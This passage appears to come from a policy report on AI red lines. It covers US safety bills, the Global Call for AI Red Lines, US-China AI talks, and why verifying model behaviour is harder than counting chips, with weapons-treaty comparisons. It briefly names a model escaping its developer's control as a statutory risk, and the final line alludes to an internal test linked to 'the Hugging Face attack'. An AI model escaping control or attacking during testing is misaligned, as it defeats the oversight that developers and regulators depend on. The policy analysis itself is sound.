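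Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft bill, which names specific outcomes, much as a red line does. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

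This goes further than the deterrence model that Anthropic recommended to California in 2024, because a judge could stop a release before anyone was hurt. But the government would have the burden of proof. In the biological example, officials would have to convince the judge with the same answers that divided the company's biologists, and would probably lose.

| Proposal | What would happen before release | Who would lose if the evidence was unclear |
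|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | The developer demonstrates safety in a government facility and gets approval | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test the model, and the developer gets approval | Probably the developer, since it needs a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards | It would depend on how the standards treated uncertainty |
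| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews the model for up to 60 days | The developer if the NSA recommends more safeguards, but the government if the review runs late |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate the developer, without binding federal safety standards | Probably the government, since it would have to justify blocking the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer tests the model and publishes a report, and registered outsiders carry out regular reviews | The government |

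A law can therefore require government evaluation without requiring developers to prove compliance. Even a licensing law puts the burden of proof on developers only if the regulator is willing to refuse an application when the evidence is mixed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in AI safety but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), legislators have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state rules.

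Even the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, most developers' new duties would not start until July 2028.

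## Could governments agree on red lines and check that they are kept?

A national law cannot stop a company in another country from publishing a dangerous model. If a regulator refuses to let the company in the biological example release its chatbot, a foreign competitor can still offer a similar one as a free download. If someone used that chatbot to start an epidemic, the disease would cross borders. Supporters of red lines have therefore asked for an international agreement. Rival governments would have to agree on what to forbid, and each would want to check that the others were complying.

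### The Global Call and its deadline

On September 22, 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in New York. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, and the list has since passed 300. It includes Hinton, Bengio, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to lead the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

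The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but they did not choose the lines. The organisers offer ten examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the lines open made the appeal easier to sign, because people who worry about killer robots and people who worry about AI self-replication could both support it, but it also postponed the hardest work. The organisers expect national regulators to license advanced systems and an international body to verify compliance. They have not specified whether inconclusive evidence would count for or against the developer.

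The plan was less ambitious than the deadline, because even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. The organisers suggested that states could endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more precisely at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch them.

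The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came close to arguing for affirmative safety there: "We do not let medicine reach a child until it is proven safe." But he asked for a pledge on child safety, which is much weaker than a rule about which models companies may release. Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the meeting, said the risks were real but that governments should not "stop the innovation".

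In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A country with little AI of its own may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits than about the risks of models built abroad. The next session will be in New York in 2027, after the Call's deadline.

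Days after the Call's launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. He has been more willing to deal directly with China.

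### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism they use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

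Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

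The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, VOA reported. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had urged the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

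The nuclear principle and the November understanding are red lines that two governments have accepted on how their own armed forces use AI. Both concern human control over military decisions, and neither requires a developer to prove anything about a model. A company in either country could respect both and still release a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon.

The incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it might not help even then. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused in February 2023 to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

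A less prominent part of the talks, on testing models, is more relevant to the evidence developers would provide. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second round of the dialogue was due on November 27. Exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to use them, but if both governments measured biological uplift in the same way, each could at least understand the other's results, which it would have to do before relying on them.

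### Do rivals fear the same disasters enough?

The Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that compete over trade and weapons still share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would harm them all. The organisers point out that states agreed the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War.

A shared fear can make an agreement worthwhile without making it stable. Suppose that releasing a risky model is worth 10 to a country, that a catastrophe would cost each of two countries 1,000, and that each release adds a probability p of catastrophe. A country's expected gain from its own release is

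10 − 1,000 × p

If p is above 1%, each country holds back out of self-interest and needs no treaty. If p is below 0.5%, both are better off when both release, so neither wants a treaty. Between these figures, each country gains by releasing its own model but loses more from the other's release. At 0.8%, for example, each gains 2 from its own release and loses 8 from its rival's. A treaty would leave both better off, but each would have a reason to cheat, so each would want inspections. The temptation to cheat is stronger if a government also fears being overtaken. The two governments may also disagree about p, just as the company's biologists do.

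James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, doubts that governments are close to an agreement. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that governments must first share a sense of danger and agree that they need to act on it. The leaders who negotiated nuclear limits remembered the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis. China, by contrast, seems to believe that it can manage AI's risks without pausing development. Lewis also wants few participants, because each one added makes agreement harder, and considers the UN the wrong place to start.

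Events since Lewis's article appeared on August 31 support much of his argument. He was too pessimistic about whether China would discuss AI's risks, since its first dialogue with the United States took place within four weeks. But by late November the talks had produced only an incident channel, an unwritten understanding and a promise of guardrails, so a formal treaty still looks distant. The two governments made more specific promises to each other than 170 countries made in Geneva, as Lewis would have expected.

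Lewis also warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States down, as it once proposed limits on conventional weapons that covered American arms but not its own. The concern is serious for a compute cap, which a negotiator could set just above what one side has used. An outcome-based prohibition is harder to skew because it applies to any model that produces the outcome. Even so, the country with the most capable models would face the most demanding proofs first.

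His argument about biological weapons is less convincing. He says they are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He also writes that nobody has used one apart from attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. He overlooks Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. States also lose little by forbidding a weapon they find nearly useless. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials saw little military value in them, and the treaty against them followed in 1972. Governments that do not want these weapons still have good reason to stop others from making them with a chatbot.

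The organisers' argument is therefore strongest for biology and much weaker for hacking, which both countries' intelligence agencies practise. Neither government is likely to promise that its own models will be unable to break into foreign computers. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

### Why behaviour is harder to inspect than chips

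Inspectors could check a cap on computing power by counting the chips in large data centres, but they could not tell from outside how a model answers questions about pathogens. To check a company's claim that its chatbot would not double a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, they would need access to the model, its tests and its safeguards.

| Claim to check | What inspectors would need | Why a government might refuse |
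|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a compute cap | Chip counts, electricity records and site visits | They would reveal the size of its data centres |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model without its refusals, the test questions, and permission to retrain a copy | Inspectors could steal the model or learn weapons secrets from the questions |
| The safeguards prevent misuse | The filters, the rules for banning users, and records of past jailbreaks | The same information would help someone get around the safeguards |
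| The company still uses the model that inspectors tested | Continuing access to the company's computers | Inspectors might see trade secrets and customers' conversations |

AI models are much easier for an inspector to steal than nuclear reactors. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. AI companies are also trying to prevent theft by rival countries, and an inspector may come from one of them.

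Some of these problems have partial solutions. Inspectors could run their tests on the host country's computers and take home only the scores. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. Chemical weapons inspectors already accept similar restrictions. They can set their instruments to report only the chemicals on the treaty's lists, which protects a factory's other secrets. Their work is easier, though, because a listed chemical has a recognisable signature, and AI inspectors have no such signature for help that would let a novice do something they otherwise couldn't.

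Inspectors would also make mistakes. If they tested 40 compliant models a year and each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing, they would report about two false violations. A national regulator can resolve doubt by withholding a licence, but an accusation of breaking a treaty is much more serious between nuclear powers. A government that believed its company was innocent might leave the treaty.

Inspectors would probably have to count chips as well as test models, because testing every declared model would not reveal undeclared ones. Armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep theirs secret. Chip counts and electricity records could at least give inspectors reason to suspect that a country had trained more models than it had declared. Guterres said that the UN's dialogue covers only civilian AI, but warned that the same models and chips were already on the battlefield.

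### Two treaties on weapons

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans activities based on their purpose. A laboratory may grow a bacterium to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The two treaties differ mainly in how members check compliance.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their relevant factories and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. A member can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though none is known to have done so. The system works less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out further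 chemical attacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Members later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

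Lewis explains why biology is so hard to inspect. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and negotiators once even considered restrictions on breweries. He adds that verification from a distance is difficult, and cites the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. (The Americans actually suspected the plant of making an ingredient for nerve gas, but the example still shows how remote evidence can mislead.)

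AI models are more like biology than chemistry, because they have a similar mix of harmless and harmful uses and their owners have as much to keep secret. But models are easier to inspect in one way, because a laboratory can clean its equipment before a visit, whereas inspectors can repeat a disputed test on a model a year later if the developer keeps an exact copy.

The OPCW can also develop red lines for chemical weapons. In March 2026 it published a report that began to list how people might misuse AI for chemical weapons, and the Call's organisers suggest that such work could form the basis of red lines. The biological convention has only a small support office, so governments would have to build most of the expertise for a biological red line elsewhere.

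### Auditing regulators instead of models

The scientists who drew up the five red lines at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed a plan that would avoid some of these inspections. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds and adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would examine each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing the audit.

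The company in the biological example would then present its evidence to its own government. Foreign auditors would check whether that government's regulator had suitable rules, and ideally whether it had the staff and powers to enforce them. The auditors would not need a copy of the model.

Aviation already works partly this way. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and the United States also does its own assessments. In 2021 American officials found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States until it improved, which took until 2023. The Americans did not have to inspect every Mexican aircraft, and the restriction gave Mexico's government a commercial reason to fix its regulator.

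But a competent regulator can still approve a dangerous product, as the American aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. The global rules would also need a common standard of proof. Otherwise, two regulators could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and both pass the audit.

The threat of losing market access would also have the least influence on the two most important countries, the United States and China. Both have enormous markets at home, and OpenAI and Anthropic already don't offer their chatbots in China. The threat would matter more to smaller AI producers, or if a large group of countries made it together. The Call's organisers cite the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which smaller states and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. A similar coalition on AI that included the European Union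 could require proof of compliance from any company that wanted to sell to the EU's 450 million people, whether or not the United States and China had joined.

Even that coalition would have little influence over a developer that gives its model away and does not need customers abroad. It also could not use market access to control models that companies keep for themselves or internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.
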